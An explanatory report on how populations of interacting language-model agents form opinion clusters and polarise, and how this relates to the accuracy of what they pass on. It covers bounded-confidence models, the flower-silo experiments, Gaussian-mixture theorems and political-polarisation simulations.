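# Polarisation among interacting language models and the accuracy of what they tell each other

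## What is meant by clustering, polarisation and information quality

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that generates text in response to the text it receives. Most people use one model at a time, in a chat window, but researchers have also connected dozens, hundreds or thousands of them so that one model's output becomes part of another's input. In some of these populations, the models form groups, exchanging messages mostly with others that express similar opinions, and the groups' opinions drift apart. In others, all the models end up expressing the same opinion. It is harder to determine whether this sorting makes the information the models pass on less accurate, because most experiments ask the models for opinions and few ask them for facts.

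### How language models come to exchange messages

In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory and a way of exchanging messages with other agents. The role comes from a prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The part of the prompt that assigns a character, an opinion or a set of traits is the persona. Some personas are detailed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives each agent a name, an age, an occupation and a level on each of five personality traits. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) runs thousands of agents on American political questions and starts them with little more than an opinion and some contacts.

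Bin Tareaf's simulated platform runs 100 agents for 30 rounds, and each agent has a 40% chance of being active in any round. The program shows an active agent its persona, its last ten actions and a feed of up to ten posts by other agents. The agent responds with one action: post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or pass. The program carries out the action and includes the results in the prompts of later rounds, which is the only way one agent can affect another.

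The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed, and a single copy of one model can play all hundred agents. The context (the text in front of the model when it answers) and the memory change instead. Some experiments give every agent a retrieval memory, a store of texts from which software adds relevant passages to the prompt. In *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked agents to describe the prettiest flower, and each agent's store of sentences about flowers changed as it heard from others. The underlying models did not change, as Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models*. So when an agent "changes its mind" in such an experiment, it is answering the same question with different text in its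 prompt. If its original store were restored, its original answers should return, apart from random variation in how models generate text.

The network determines which agents hear from which others. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with, or listen to, those who are similar. In these systems it can arise from the agents' own choices, as when Piao and colleagues let them decide whom to contact, or the experimenter can build it in. McGuinness and colleagues allow each agent to hear only from a set number of others whose latest answers most resemble its own, and Bin Tareaf's feed ranks posts partly by how close the author's opinion is to the reader's. A segregated cluster is a group of agents that exchange far more messages among themselves than with the rest. Finding one is less surprising when the rules already favour it, so Bin Tareaf reran ten experimental conditions without the closeness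 term.

### Three things that studies call polarisation

In this report, polarisation means the division of a population's opinions into opposed camps. Researchers also use the word for opinions becoming more extreme and for networks splitting into segregated clusters.

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, each agent rates a proposed gun law from −3 (firmly against) to +3 (firmly for). All ten start at +1, and each hears from a random selection of the others. If all ten move to +3, their opinions become more extreme, but they still agree completely. If five move from +1 to −1 instead, the population splits in two, although nobody is more extreme (everyone is still one step from neutral) and the agents still hear from each other at random. If all ten stay at +1 but the network divides into two groups of five that never exchange messages, the network is completely segregated even though every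 agent holds the same opinion.

In actual runs the changes often come together, though not in a fixed order. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) distinguishes runs in which the network separates first from runs in which opinions diverge first. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (Stępień, Janik and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between extremeness, clustering (how strongly similar opinions sit together in the network) and separation (how strongly the structure divides opposing groups). *SimPol* (2026) reports that Bramson and colleagues found nine distinct ways to measure polarisation when opinions lie on a single scale and there is no network. These include the overall spread, the distance between group averages, the agreement within each group and the evenness of group sizes. Agreement within each group can be strong even when the overall spread is small.

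Papers define polarisation differently, so two of them can agree on everything that happened in a population but disagree about whether it polarised. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), polarisation is the variance of beliefs. Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues count a system as polarised when every agent is nearly certain of one option. This may be the same option for all of them, so unanimity qualifies. A survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, averages the distance in belief between connected users and also requires a fragmented network. Two unanimous camps with no tie between them would score zero on that average, because every connected pair agrees.

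In the flower experiments and the models built on them, a silo is the set of agents whose answers currently favour the same option. Its members need not form a segregated cluster, because a silo is defined by agents' answers regardless of their contacts. Consensus is the state in which all or nearly all agents hold the same opinion, whether true or false.

An echo chamber is a segregated cluster in which hearing mostly agreement strengthens the members' opinions. The survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues notes that the field has no single agreed definition, and many studies use a weaker one than this. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), for instance, tests only for "structural" echo chambers, which are visible in who interacts with whom, and does not test for changes in belief. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo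 chambers* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a group must be separate from the rest and close in opinion, and the largest gap in opinion between any two members must shrink over the group's lifetime. Even this last requirement shows only that the members' opinions converged, which can happen without any of them becoming more convinced. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers*, use the term for a chatbot that tends to agree with its user, which involves one model and one person rather than models sorting into clusters.

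### Measuring camps and clusters

Some measures use only the opinions themselves. Variance measures how widely they spread, and extremity is their average distance from neutral. Bimodality means that the distribution has two humps. It is usually measured with Sarle's coefficient, which is 1/3 for a bell curve, about 0.555 for a flat distribution and 1 for a population divided equally between two points. The coefficient is 1 whether those points are −3 and +3 or −0.1 and +0.1, because it depends only on the distribution's shape. The variance is 9 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

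*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, variance in its model always shrinks to zero, while bimodality-type measures settle at a value that depends on the network. The same run would count as agreement on one measure and as lasting division on the other. Stępień and colleagues require both a bimodality coefficient above 0.555 and sufficient distance between the peaks, which seems sensible.

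Other measures look at ties. Take two camps of equal size with ten ties among their members: four inside one camp, four inside the other and two across. The E-I index compares external ties (E) with internal ones (I):

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I) = (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6

It runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all of them cross.

Modularity is the share of ties that are internal to a camp minus the share expected by chance. The ten ties here have twenty ends, ten in each camp. If we paired the ends at random, both ends of a tie would be in the first camp with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and likewise for the second, so the expected internal share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The actual internal share is 0.8, so modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

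Modularity cannot exceed 0.5 in this example, so a value of 0.3 is hard to interpret. Assortativity, as Newman defines it in *Mixing patterns in networks*, divides modularity by its maximum, which is 1 minus the share of within-group links expected by chance. Here that gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Boudourides (2026) states the general relation between the two measures in *Interior-Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics*.

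| Case | E-I index | Modularity | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal camps, 8 of 10 ties internal | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Equal camps, random mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal camps, all ties internal | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Camps of 90% and 10%, random mixing | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that the E-I index can be low even when agents haven't sorted at all. If one camp holds 90% of the agents, and all agents have about the same number of ties, random mixing puts 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of ties inside a camp. The E-I index is then −0.64, lower than in the worked example. Bin Tareaf meets an extreme form of this problem when nearly every agent takes the same side, which makes nearly every tie internal by construction. He therefore always interprets the index together with the variance.

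Modularity is zero under random mixing only if the camps are fixed beforehand, for instance by opinion. Many studies instead let an algorithm search the network for the division with the highest modularity, and such a search will find some pattern even in noise. Stępień and colleagues cite earlier work by Salloum and colleagues in which eight structural measures gave raised scores on random networks with no groups planted in them. A modularity of 0.3 therefore needs to be compared with the value the same procedure gives on a random network of the same kind.

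A tie also means only that two agents can communicate. Bin Tareaf therefore adds a measure of the fraction of replies between agents on opposite sides, which comes closer to the messages themselves.

### Measuring information quality

Information quality here means how accurate the agents' statements are against a ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the agents. Measures of clustering and polarisation do not assess this accuracy. Information quality also covers completeness and calibration where a study measures them. Completeness is whether the relevant facts reach those who need them, and calibration is whether statements made with 80% confidence turn out true about 80% of the time.

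A question of taste has no ground truth. If thirty agents start with a variety of favourite flowers and end in two silos, one for roses and one for orchids, the population has lost variety but has not become less correct. Much the same is true of whether gun laws should be stricter. An answer may rest on factual claims that could be checked, but the answer itself, which Piao and colleagues record on a five-point scale from left to right, is neither true nor false. An experiment that asks only such questions cannot detect a loss of accuracy, even if its agents become deeply divided.

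A ground truth alone isn't enough either. Bin Tareaf first screened fourteen quantities published by the World Bank, checking that the model got them wrong by a useful margin and that agents gave different answers. Six passed. He rejected Kenya's population because every agent gave the same figure, 3% off, which left the group nothing to improve or make worse.

With a suitable question, one can score accuracy at four levels, and the scores can differ. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and seven of ten agents give it. The agents form two clusters of five. The seven correct agents could be split between the clusters four and three, or five and two.

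In either arrangement, an agent picked at random is right 70% of the time, and a pooled vote of all ten comes out seven to three for the truth. The arrangements differ at the level of the cluster. With four correct agents in one cluster and three in the other, both clusters have a correct majority, whereas with five and two, the majority in the weaker cluster is wrong. The fourth level is what a reader receives who hears only one cluster, which depends on how accurate its members are and which of them post. If one of the two correct agents in the weaker cluster never posts, three of the four agents its reader hears from are wrong.

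So sorting can leave a reader worse informed even when neither the individual agents nor their pooled vote has become less accurate. A study that reports only the average agent's accuracy, or only the pooled vote's, would miss this effect.

For numerical estimates, the pooled answer is usually the average, and its squared error always equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. If the truth is 10 and two agents say 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The variance is 9, so the group's answer of 11 has a squared error of 1. If both agents settle on 14, the variance falls to 0 and the group's squared error rises to 16. Bin Tareaf applies this identity to the logarithms of the estimates, so that a guess of twice the true figure counts as much as a guess of half.

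Measuring completeness requires a different kind of task, such as the hidden-profile task that Bin Tareaf borrows from social psychology. Agents choose between two candidates. Eight facts that every agent knows favour the weaker candidate. The facts that favour the better one are divided among the agents, each of which has two in memory that the others lack. Every message in the discussion may be true, but the group will still choose badly if the agents never mention these unshared facts.

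It also matters whether a study scores agents' private answers or their posts. Bin Tareaf collects opinions and estimates privately, off the platform, so that an agent's readiness to post does not distort the result. This is a good way to measure the accuracy of an agent or of a pooled vote, but it does not measure the accuracy of the posts, which are all that other agents or a human reader of the platform would have seen.

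## Mathematical models of how clusters form

Mathematicians studied how groups form opinions long before language models could exchange messages, and their early models rarely produced lasting disagreement. In the simplest, an opinion is a number, and every agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of everyone's. If all the weights are positive, the numbers converge. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) quotes Robert Abelson, who wrote in 1964 that universal agreement was such a common result that one had to ask "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps.

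### Averaging within a threshold

One assumption that works is that agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Two teams introduced models of this kind independently in 2000, as the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) recounts, and researchers call them bounded-confidence models. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, all agents update at once. Each moves to the plain average of the opinions, its own included, that lie within a threshold ε of its current one:

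x_i(t + 1) = average of all x_j(t) for which |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose six agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.25, the three low agents hear only each other and all move to 0.2, while the three high agents move to 0.8. This leaves two clusters, 0.6 apart, after one round, and the positions don't change again. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent at 0.3 also hears 0.7 and 0.8 and moves to 0.42, while the agent at 0.7 moves to 0.58. The outer agents also move inwards, and all six reach 0.5 in the third round.

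That population started with a gap in the middle, so it isn't surprising that it can split. Camps can also form without a gap. If six agents are spaced evenly from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.2, each hears its immediate neighbours, so a chain of contact joins the lowest to the highest.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
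| 4 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A and F move first, because they have neighbours on one side only. By round 4, A has come within 0.2 of C. C now averages two opinions from below (A and B) but only one from above (D), which lowers it to 0.38. D moves up for the same reason. The gap between C and D is now 0.24, so the chain is broken.

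Hegselmann and Krause observed this mechanism in larger populations. Opinions cluster near the edges, and these clusters draw in agents from the thinly populated middle until a gap opens there. Under their rule, the gap never closes. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) summarises results showing that the process stops after a finite number of rounds and that the final clusters always lie more than ε apart.

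The number of surviving clusters depends mostly on the threshold, ε. From one random starting set of 625 opinions between 0 and 1, Hegselmann and Krause's program produced 38 surviving opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. They then ran 50 simulations at each of 40 thresholds and found the same progression.

The other founding model comes from *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues. At each step, two agents are picked at random. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, both move towards each other by a fraction μ of the difference; otherwise neither moves. With d = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, agents at 0.2 and 0.4 would both move to 0.3. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001), a follow-up by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb that the number of large clusters is the whole-number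 part of 1/(2d). A threshold of 0.2 gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, hence two clusters, and above about 0.3 there is only one. The value of μ matters little over a wide range, as the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) confirms.

A population can fragment thoroughly without dividing into two opposed camps. Deffuant and colleagues also gave each agent a list of yes-or-no opinions on several subjects, and let two agents influence each other only if they already agreed on enough of the subjects. Clusters formed again, but one cluster's opinions did not predict another's.

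Not every cluster lasts. Weisbuch and colleagues ran 192 agents with a threshold of 0.2 and eight that were more open, with a threshold of 0.4. Two large clusters formed, near 0.35 and 0.75, and looked settled. But the eight open agents stayed around 0.5, exchanging opinions with both sides and slowly drawing them together. Once the clusters came within 0.2 of each other, they merged, after about 60 meetings per agent. An observer who stopped earlier would have reported a lasting division. Researchers studying language models face the same question of when to stop.

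### Silos among agents that discuss flowers

The flower experiment by McGuinness and colleagues resembles bounded confidence, although its agents exchange sentences. It used 30 copies of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Each agent's retrieval memory started with a different random selection of sentences written by ChatGPT. Every round, software turned each agent's one-sentence answer about the prettiest flower into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so comparing the lists gave a distance between any two agents.

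The program then picked one of the agent's k nearest neighbours at random. Usually the agent stored the neighbour's sentence in its memory. With probability p, the neighbour instead repeated the agent's own sentence, which has the same effect as the agent querying itself. An agent that has just stored a sentence about roses is more likely to name roses next time. Its nearest neighbours are then more likely to be other agents that name roses, and they supply more sentences about roses. So silos can start from small chance differences in what each agent receives and stores early on.

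An agent with a threshold may find nobody close enough to listen to, but an agent with the limit k = 5 always has five neighbours, however different they are. Suppose that agents naming the same flower always give the most similar answers. A silo is then closed to outside answers once it has more than k members. In a rose silo of four, each agent's neighbours are the three other members and two outsiders, so the agents still see answers naming other flowers. In a silo of six, all five neighbours are fellow members, so no agent sees an outside answer.

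McGuinness and colleagues ran each combination of k and p from eight random starts, for 80 rounds, and classified the resulting systems. In a stable system, several silos persist and no agent changes silo. In an unstable system, the number of silos stays the same but some agents move between them. In a decaying system, one silo is still absorbing the others when the run ends. Some systems had already reached a single silo by then.

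When k was small, the populations typically settled into several stable silos. The number of silos fell as k rose, and when agents could hear from about half the population, the populations typically ended in one silo. Above that level, the populations were again more likely to have several silos by round 80, especially when p was high, but these silos were unstable or decaying. When p = 1, no agent hears another's answer, so every flower named at the start survives.

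McGuinness and colleagues compare this reversal with research suggesting that people exposed to too much information become more polarised. But a high p slows the exchange of answers, and some of the populations that were divided at large k had probably just not finished merging. In the authors' own longer run, with k = 29, so that every agent could hear every other, and p = 0.2, the population still had unstable silos at round 80 but only one silo after about round 105. Silos at small k are better evidence of lasting division, because their closed membership gives them a reason to persist. All of these results come from one small model answering one question of taste.

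### Replacing each language model with two bell curves

Language models are slow to run, and nobody can prove much about what they'll do next. The Gaussian mixture paper by Wang and colleagues, who include three members of the flower team, replaces each language model with a simple random-number generator that has an adjustable preference and a small memory.

The version analysed mathematically has two possible opinions, say roses and orchids, located at −1 and +1 on a line. An agent has a weight w between 0 and 1, its degree of certainty in −1. To answer, it picks −1 with probability w and +1 otherwise, then draws a number from a bell curve centred on the chosen point with standard deviation s. Answers fall close to −1 or +1 and are easy to tell apart when s is small, but when s is large, an answer such as −0.1 could easily have come from either curve. The retrieval memory is a list of r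 such numbers.

One step goes as follows. The program picks an agent at random to update and another at random to answer (occasionally the same one). The answer enters the first agent's memory and displaces the stored number farthest from it. The agent then reconsiders its weight in light of every number x in memory, using the function

h(w, x) = w / (w + (1 − w) exp(2x / s²))

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that x came from the curve at −1, for an agent that started with certainty w. Suppose an undecided agent, with w = 0.5, receives a number slightly on the rose side, x = −0.25. With s = 0.5, the exponential is exp(−2) = 0.135 and h is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.88. With s = 1, the exponential is exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and h is 0.62, because the same answer is weaker evidence when answers vary more.

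The agent's new weight is the average of h over its memory. Suppose s and w are both 0.5 and the memory holds two −1s and three +1s. A new answer of −1 then replaces one of the +1s. The memory now holds three −1s, each with an h of nearly 1, and two +1s, each with an h of nearly 0, so the new weight is about 3/5 = 0.6. The agent will now answer −1 slightly more often, which makes other agents more likely to move the same way.

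Once all five stored numbers are near −1, the weight rises quickly, because each update multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by exp(2/0.25), about 3,000. Most of the memory is unchanged between updates, but the rule counts it as new evidence each time, so the agents become almost certain based on five short messages.

The full simulation is closer to the flower experiment. It has 30 agents and 30 options. Each agent starts out nearly certain of a different option, and its k nearest neighbours are the agents with the most similar weights. Wang and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each value of k with p = 0 and found that a larger k left fewer silos. All 50 runs with k = 29 and p = 0.2 had collapsed to a single silo by round 200. In the runs they compare, however, the simulation reached two silos more slowly than the language models did, at about round 75 rather than round 22, and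 its agents then switched sides less often.

They suggest two reasons for this. A sentence added to a language model's memory can affect its next answer, whereas a number in the stand-in's memory affects its answers only through the weight. The flower experiment also measures an agent's opinion from a single sentence, so an agent with mixed preferences can seem to change sides when it has only given a different answer.

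Two slips in Wang and colleagues' paper could mislead a reader who wants to reuse its definitions, though neither affects the theorems. McGuinness and colleagues measure stability as the share of agents that stay in the same silo from one round to the next, so a value of 1 means that no agent moves. Wang and colleagues define it, in both the formula and the text, as the share that switch, but still call a system stable when the value is 1. By that definition, every agent in a stable system changes silo every round. The second slip is that in the step-by-step description of the two-option model, a new answer replaces the nearest stored number, but in the simulation and the proofs it replaces the farthest.

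### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem concerns a population in which any agent may hear any other. Whatever state the system starts in, it has at least a fixed positive probability of being polarised after (5r + 2)m updates, where m is the number of agents and r is how many numbers each agent stores. With 30 agents storing five numbers each, that is 810 updates. If the system has not polarised by then, it has at least the same chance in each further 810 updates, so it eventually polarises with probability one.

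Agents count as "polarised" here even if they all agree, so the theorem doesn't imply disagreement. The formal condition is that every weight is close to 0 or 1 and every number in an agent's memory is near that agent's own pole. With s = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5 around each pole, for instance, each weight must be below 0.018 or above 0.982. In the full simulation with wide contact, the agents ended up agreeing every time.

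The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long polarisation takes. It describes one sequence of chance events that would polarise the population and calculates a minimum probability for that sequence. For 30 agents with five stored numbers and s = 0.5, that minimum is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The simulations suggest that polarisation happens vastly faster than this minimum implies.

The second theorem is about division in the ordinary sense. It assumes that the population is already polarised, that agents hear only from their k nearest neighbours, and that each pole has more than k members. Agents therefore hear only from their own camp, as in the rose silo of six. Only a stray answer can disturb this state, such as one that a member of the rose camp draws far from −1. The theorem gives a minimum probability that this does not happen over a given number of updates.

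For 30 agents, Wang and colleagues calculate these minimum probabilities:

| Standard deviation of answers (s) | After about 200 updates | After about 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 |
| 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.000003 |
| 0.3 | about one in a billion | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The steep fall comes from multiplying many probabilities. At s = 0.2, a single answer lands within 0.5 of its pole 98.76% of the time, but the chance that 204 answers in a row do so is 0.9876²⁰⁴, or about 0.078. Wang and colleagues call the probability of remaining polarised "high" for s up to 0.2 over this period, which their own figure doesn't support. At s = 0.1, an answer would have to be five standard deviations from its pole to stray by 0.5.

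These are lower bounds, so the tiny values at s = 0.3 don't mean that the camps will dissolve. One answer slightly outside the permitted range breaks the theorem's condition, yet an agent with four other numbers near its pole would usually stay where it is. The theorem guarantees persistence when answers vary little, but its bound is almost uninformative when they vary more. Two hundred updates is also a short time, about seven per agent.

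No division in this model is permanent, because a bell curve has no outer limit and a long enough run of extreme answers can move any agent to the other pole. Clusters can therefore merge, as they eventually did among Weisbuch's open-minded agents, whereas a split in Hegselmann and Krause's model lasts forever.

More distinct options can help keep a population divided or help unite it, depending on who hears whom. When each camp is closed, distinct options help maintain the division because hardly any answer from one camp could pass for the other's. In simulations where everyone could hear everyone, Wang and colleagues found that moving the options further apart made the population reach a single silo sooner, up to the point where the curves barely overlapped.

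### What a model without language can explain

These models explain how a population can divide even when no agent starts out hostile or biased towards a side. Selective contact is enough to divide it, and closed membership then keeps the camps apart. The models also explain why wide contact tends to end in agreement, and why a run that stops early can look more divided than it would if it continued. The agents consist of a few numbers, so none of this requires intelligence or an understanding of what the messages mean.

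Language models may not follow these rules. Bounded-confidence models are transparent, but *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they have "no notion of language". In these models, an opinion of 0.3 has the same effect whether it comes with a good argument, a bad one or none. The Gaussian stand-in updates by Bayes' rule, but the same paper cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that language models violate Bayesian norms when they receive conflicting evidence. A mixture also leaves out the effects of training. In the flower experiment, training might lead the language model to favour a certain flower regardless of what its memory contains, and the two-option model does not represent such a preference.

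*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits two older averaging rules to the opinions that language models express over the course of a discussion. The first, known as the DeGroot model, is a plain weighted average. In the second, by Friedkin and Johnsen, each agent keeps some weight on its starting opinion, which can also produce lasting disagreement without any threshold. In an example that Hegselmann and Krause reproduce, four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

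Agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed both rules closely. Those running on Mistral Large fitted worst and placed almost no weight on their initial opinions. Their estimated openness to others was 0.98, where 1 means complete reliance on others. GPT-4o mini had the lowest openness, at 0.82. So a formula that describes one model well may describe another badly. A persona that stays in the prompt could keep agents closer to their initial opinions, and the flower agents had no such persona. Experiments are also needed to measure how strongly a given model follows the majority of the messages it receives.

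The threshold in bounded-confidence models can also be tested. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets up discussions between two agents with assigned opinions on twelve topics, such as climate change, and estimates how far an agent's opinion moves for a given initial difference. Under bounded confidence, opinions should not move when the difference exceeds the threshold. If agents still change their opinions when the difference is large, something else must explain their clusters, such as a limit on which other agents they hear from.

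Wang and colleagues represent each language model by its answers to 30 questions and find that mixtures of bell curves seem to describe those answers well. They caution that, before their theorems could be applied to language models, someone would still have to prove this and show that the mixtures interact in the way language models do. They call these conditions a sequence of "ifs", each possibly harder to establish than the one before.

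Even a perfect stand-in of this kind would leave the question of accuracy open, because none of these models contains a ground truth. Deffuant and colleagues mention experience of the external world as a possible extension, and other models include a true value that attracts opinions. Without a true value in the model, whether division or consensus looks more accurate depends on which answer is later taken as correct. In the first example of six agents, a threshold of 0.25 left camps at 0.2 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 brought everyone to 0.5. If the right answer is 0.5, all six agents are wrong by 0.3 when divided and correct after consensus. If it is 0.2, three of the divided agents are correct and three are wrong by 0.6, whereas after consensus all six are wrong by 0.3, so the average error is the same.

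In Deffuant's model, the accuracy of the population's average opinion does not show whether clusters have formed. When two agents meet, one's opinion moves up by exactly as much as the other's moves down, so the average never changes. It is therefore as accurate after the population has split into five clusters as it was before the first meeting.

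## Experiments in which agents divide into camps

In the bounded-confidence models, camps form because a rule stops agents from listening to distant opinions. Experiments with language models can leave out this rule and let the agents choose their own contacts and opinions. Piao and colleagues did this with agents discussing American politics, and the agents divided into a left and a right camp on every political issue for which they ran a full population.

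### A thousand agents that choose their contacts

Each population in the main runs consists of 1,000 agents discussing one of three issues: support for the Democrats or Republicans, gun control, or a ban on abortion. All the agents run on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. An agent's opinion is one of five positions: left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right or right. At the start, 40% of agents are neutral, 20% hold each moderate position, 10% are left and 10% are right. The program assigns these opinions at random to agents in a network where each has about four contacts.

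Every round has three stages. In self-expression, the agent receives its assigned opinion and writes a tweet of about 50 words to persuade itself of that opinion. This text serves as its memory. In communication, the agent sees its own opinion and text next to those of a contact, and says whether it would enjoy sharing its thoughts with that person further. If it says no, the program assigns a random new partner. The agent then writes a short message to persuade its partner. In the opinion update, the agent reads the messages from its contacts, picks one of the five positions and gives reasons, which become its text for the next round.

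If an agent keeps the partners it agrees with and replaces the others at random, its contacts gradually become more like-minded, even though it cannot search the population for allies. Piao and colleagues stress that they built in no mechanism to produce this. But in the prompt they put the two opinions side by side and ask about enjoyment, which makes agreement an obvious basis for the answer.

Opinions moved away from the starting distribution in fewer than ten rounds. By the end, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on the parties, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on guns. The other agents formed two camps, and the left camp was larger.

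Contacts within a camp rose by between 156.8% and 382.7%, and ended at 48.5% to 88.3% of all contacts. Part of this rise comes from the camps growing as neutral agents join them, rather than from agents choosing partners in their own camp. With 30% of agents on each side at the start, random contact would put 18% of contacts within a camp (0.09 + 0.09). If every neutral agent then joined a side and the camps were equal, random contact would put 50% within a camp, a rise of 178%.

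The share of interactions between opposing camps is better evidence that the agents sorted themselves. If agents had interacted at random, this share would have risen from 18% to 50% as the neutral agents disappeared, but in Piao and colleagues' populations it was only 7.4% to 10.2%. Modularity also rose above 0.3 on guns and abortion, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equal camps.

To find out whether this sorting affected opinions, Piao and colleagues ran one version in which agents met random partners and another in which they kept their original contacts. In both versions, one camp grew to about 75% of the population. A fixed network also limits contact, so limited contact alone was not enough to keep two balanced camps. The ties had to change in response to opinions, as they did in the flower experiment.

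The clusters also partly meet the stricter definition of an echo chamber. Agents whose like-minded contacts held more extreme opinions than their own tended to become more extreme. However, only 29.1% of agents had more than three quarters of their interactions with like-minded sources. Contact with opponents also made some agents more extreme, but Piao and colleagues found this "backfire" effect in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents. Agents asked to rate others from 1 to 5 gave the lowest ratings to the opposing camp and described its members with words such as "rigid" and "opinionated".

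### Why the left camp was larger

Piao and colleagues looked for the source of the imbalance by testing pairs of agents. One agent sent a persuasive message to another that already held the same opinion, so neither had a reason to change. Right-leaning agents still occasionally moved to the left, but left-leaning agents never moved to the right. The agents' texts contained similar slips, such as an agent with a neutral opinion writing that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Piao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a left-leaning bias that earlier studies had found in OpenAI's models. Populations running on Meta's Llama-3 leaned right instead.

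Piao and colleagues then added a self-check to all three stages. In a second prompt, they asked the agent whether its text matched its opinion, whether its message was persuasive enough and whether its change of opinion was plausible. If the answer was no, the agent tried again, and after a set number of failures it skipped the stage. This reduced inconsistency in the pair test by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue. The full populations still divided, but into camps of roughly equal size. They conclude that the division comes from interaction and not from the model's political bias.

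The result shows that a population can divide without a strong drift to one side. But the self-check may do more than remove errors. On average, more than 60% of opinion updates failed it at least once. Rejecting so many changes makes opinions more stable, which would help preserve both camps when the starting distribution is symmetrical. The check also discards messages that the agent doesn't consider persuasive. The populations had divided without the check, so neither effect can explain the division, but both could contribute to the balance between the camps.

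Piao and colleagues call the outcome human-like, partly because the agents' split between left, neutral and right is closer to Twitter data than sets of human data are to each other. This test is easy to pass because the human data they collected varies so widely, with a neutral share ranging from 3% among political blogs to 43% on Reddit.

### How the prompts may have contributed

Before any agent has sent a message, the prompts describe a dispute in which people are divided into five standpoints, and instruct agents to persuade themselves and others. When the topic is the parties, the neutral position is having no "tendency", yet the update prompt asks whether the agent has been persuaded to "decide your tendency". This wording could steer agents away from neutrality.

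GPT-3.5 also learned from much human text in which Democrats and Republicans are already opponents. A model told to support one party can draw on that text for arguments and for a low opinion of the other side. The camps might then reproduce a pattern from that text, and the exchange of messages might do little more than bring it out. Party names can't be the whole explanation, because more of the neutral agents took sides on guns and abortion than on the parties themselves, but those disputes are also familiar from human text.

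Agents in this experiment report their own opinions by picking one of the five positions. This is reasonable for an agent whose only lasting state is that position and a short text. But Piao and colleagues found in their own checks that positions and texts often disagreed, so the messages may have divided less sharply than the positions. An independent rating of the messages would show how sharply they divided.

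Piao and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts and repeated the experiment under other conditions. Populations running on GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3 also divided. They left out Claude 3 because it answered only about 10% of the political questions. They also tried 2,000 agents, several starting networks, and a start with 80% neutral agents and none at the extremes. The mostly neutral population took longer to divide but eventually did. Agents also formed camps when they debated immigration, but those who discussed whether the Earth is flat soon agreed.

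Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made more difference. At 0.5 instead of the usual 1, opinions became less extreme and agents with similar opinions clustered less. Agents changed only 1.32% of their ties per round, less than half the rate at higher settings. This fits the idea that the camps depend on agents replacing their contacts, but it also means a technical setting can weaken the result.

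These repeats make it unlikely that the division is specific to GPT-3.5 or to one starting network. They don't test the effect of the prompts, because the agents still read about a divided public and had to persuade each other. A better test would have agents discuss an invented dispute, with instructions only to exchange views. Experiments that vary the persona and the model separately can also help distinguish between the explanations.

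### Closed and open discussion groups

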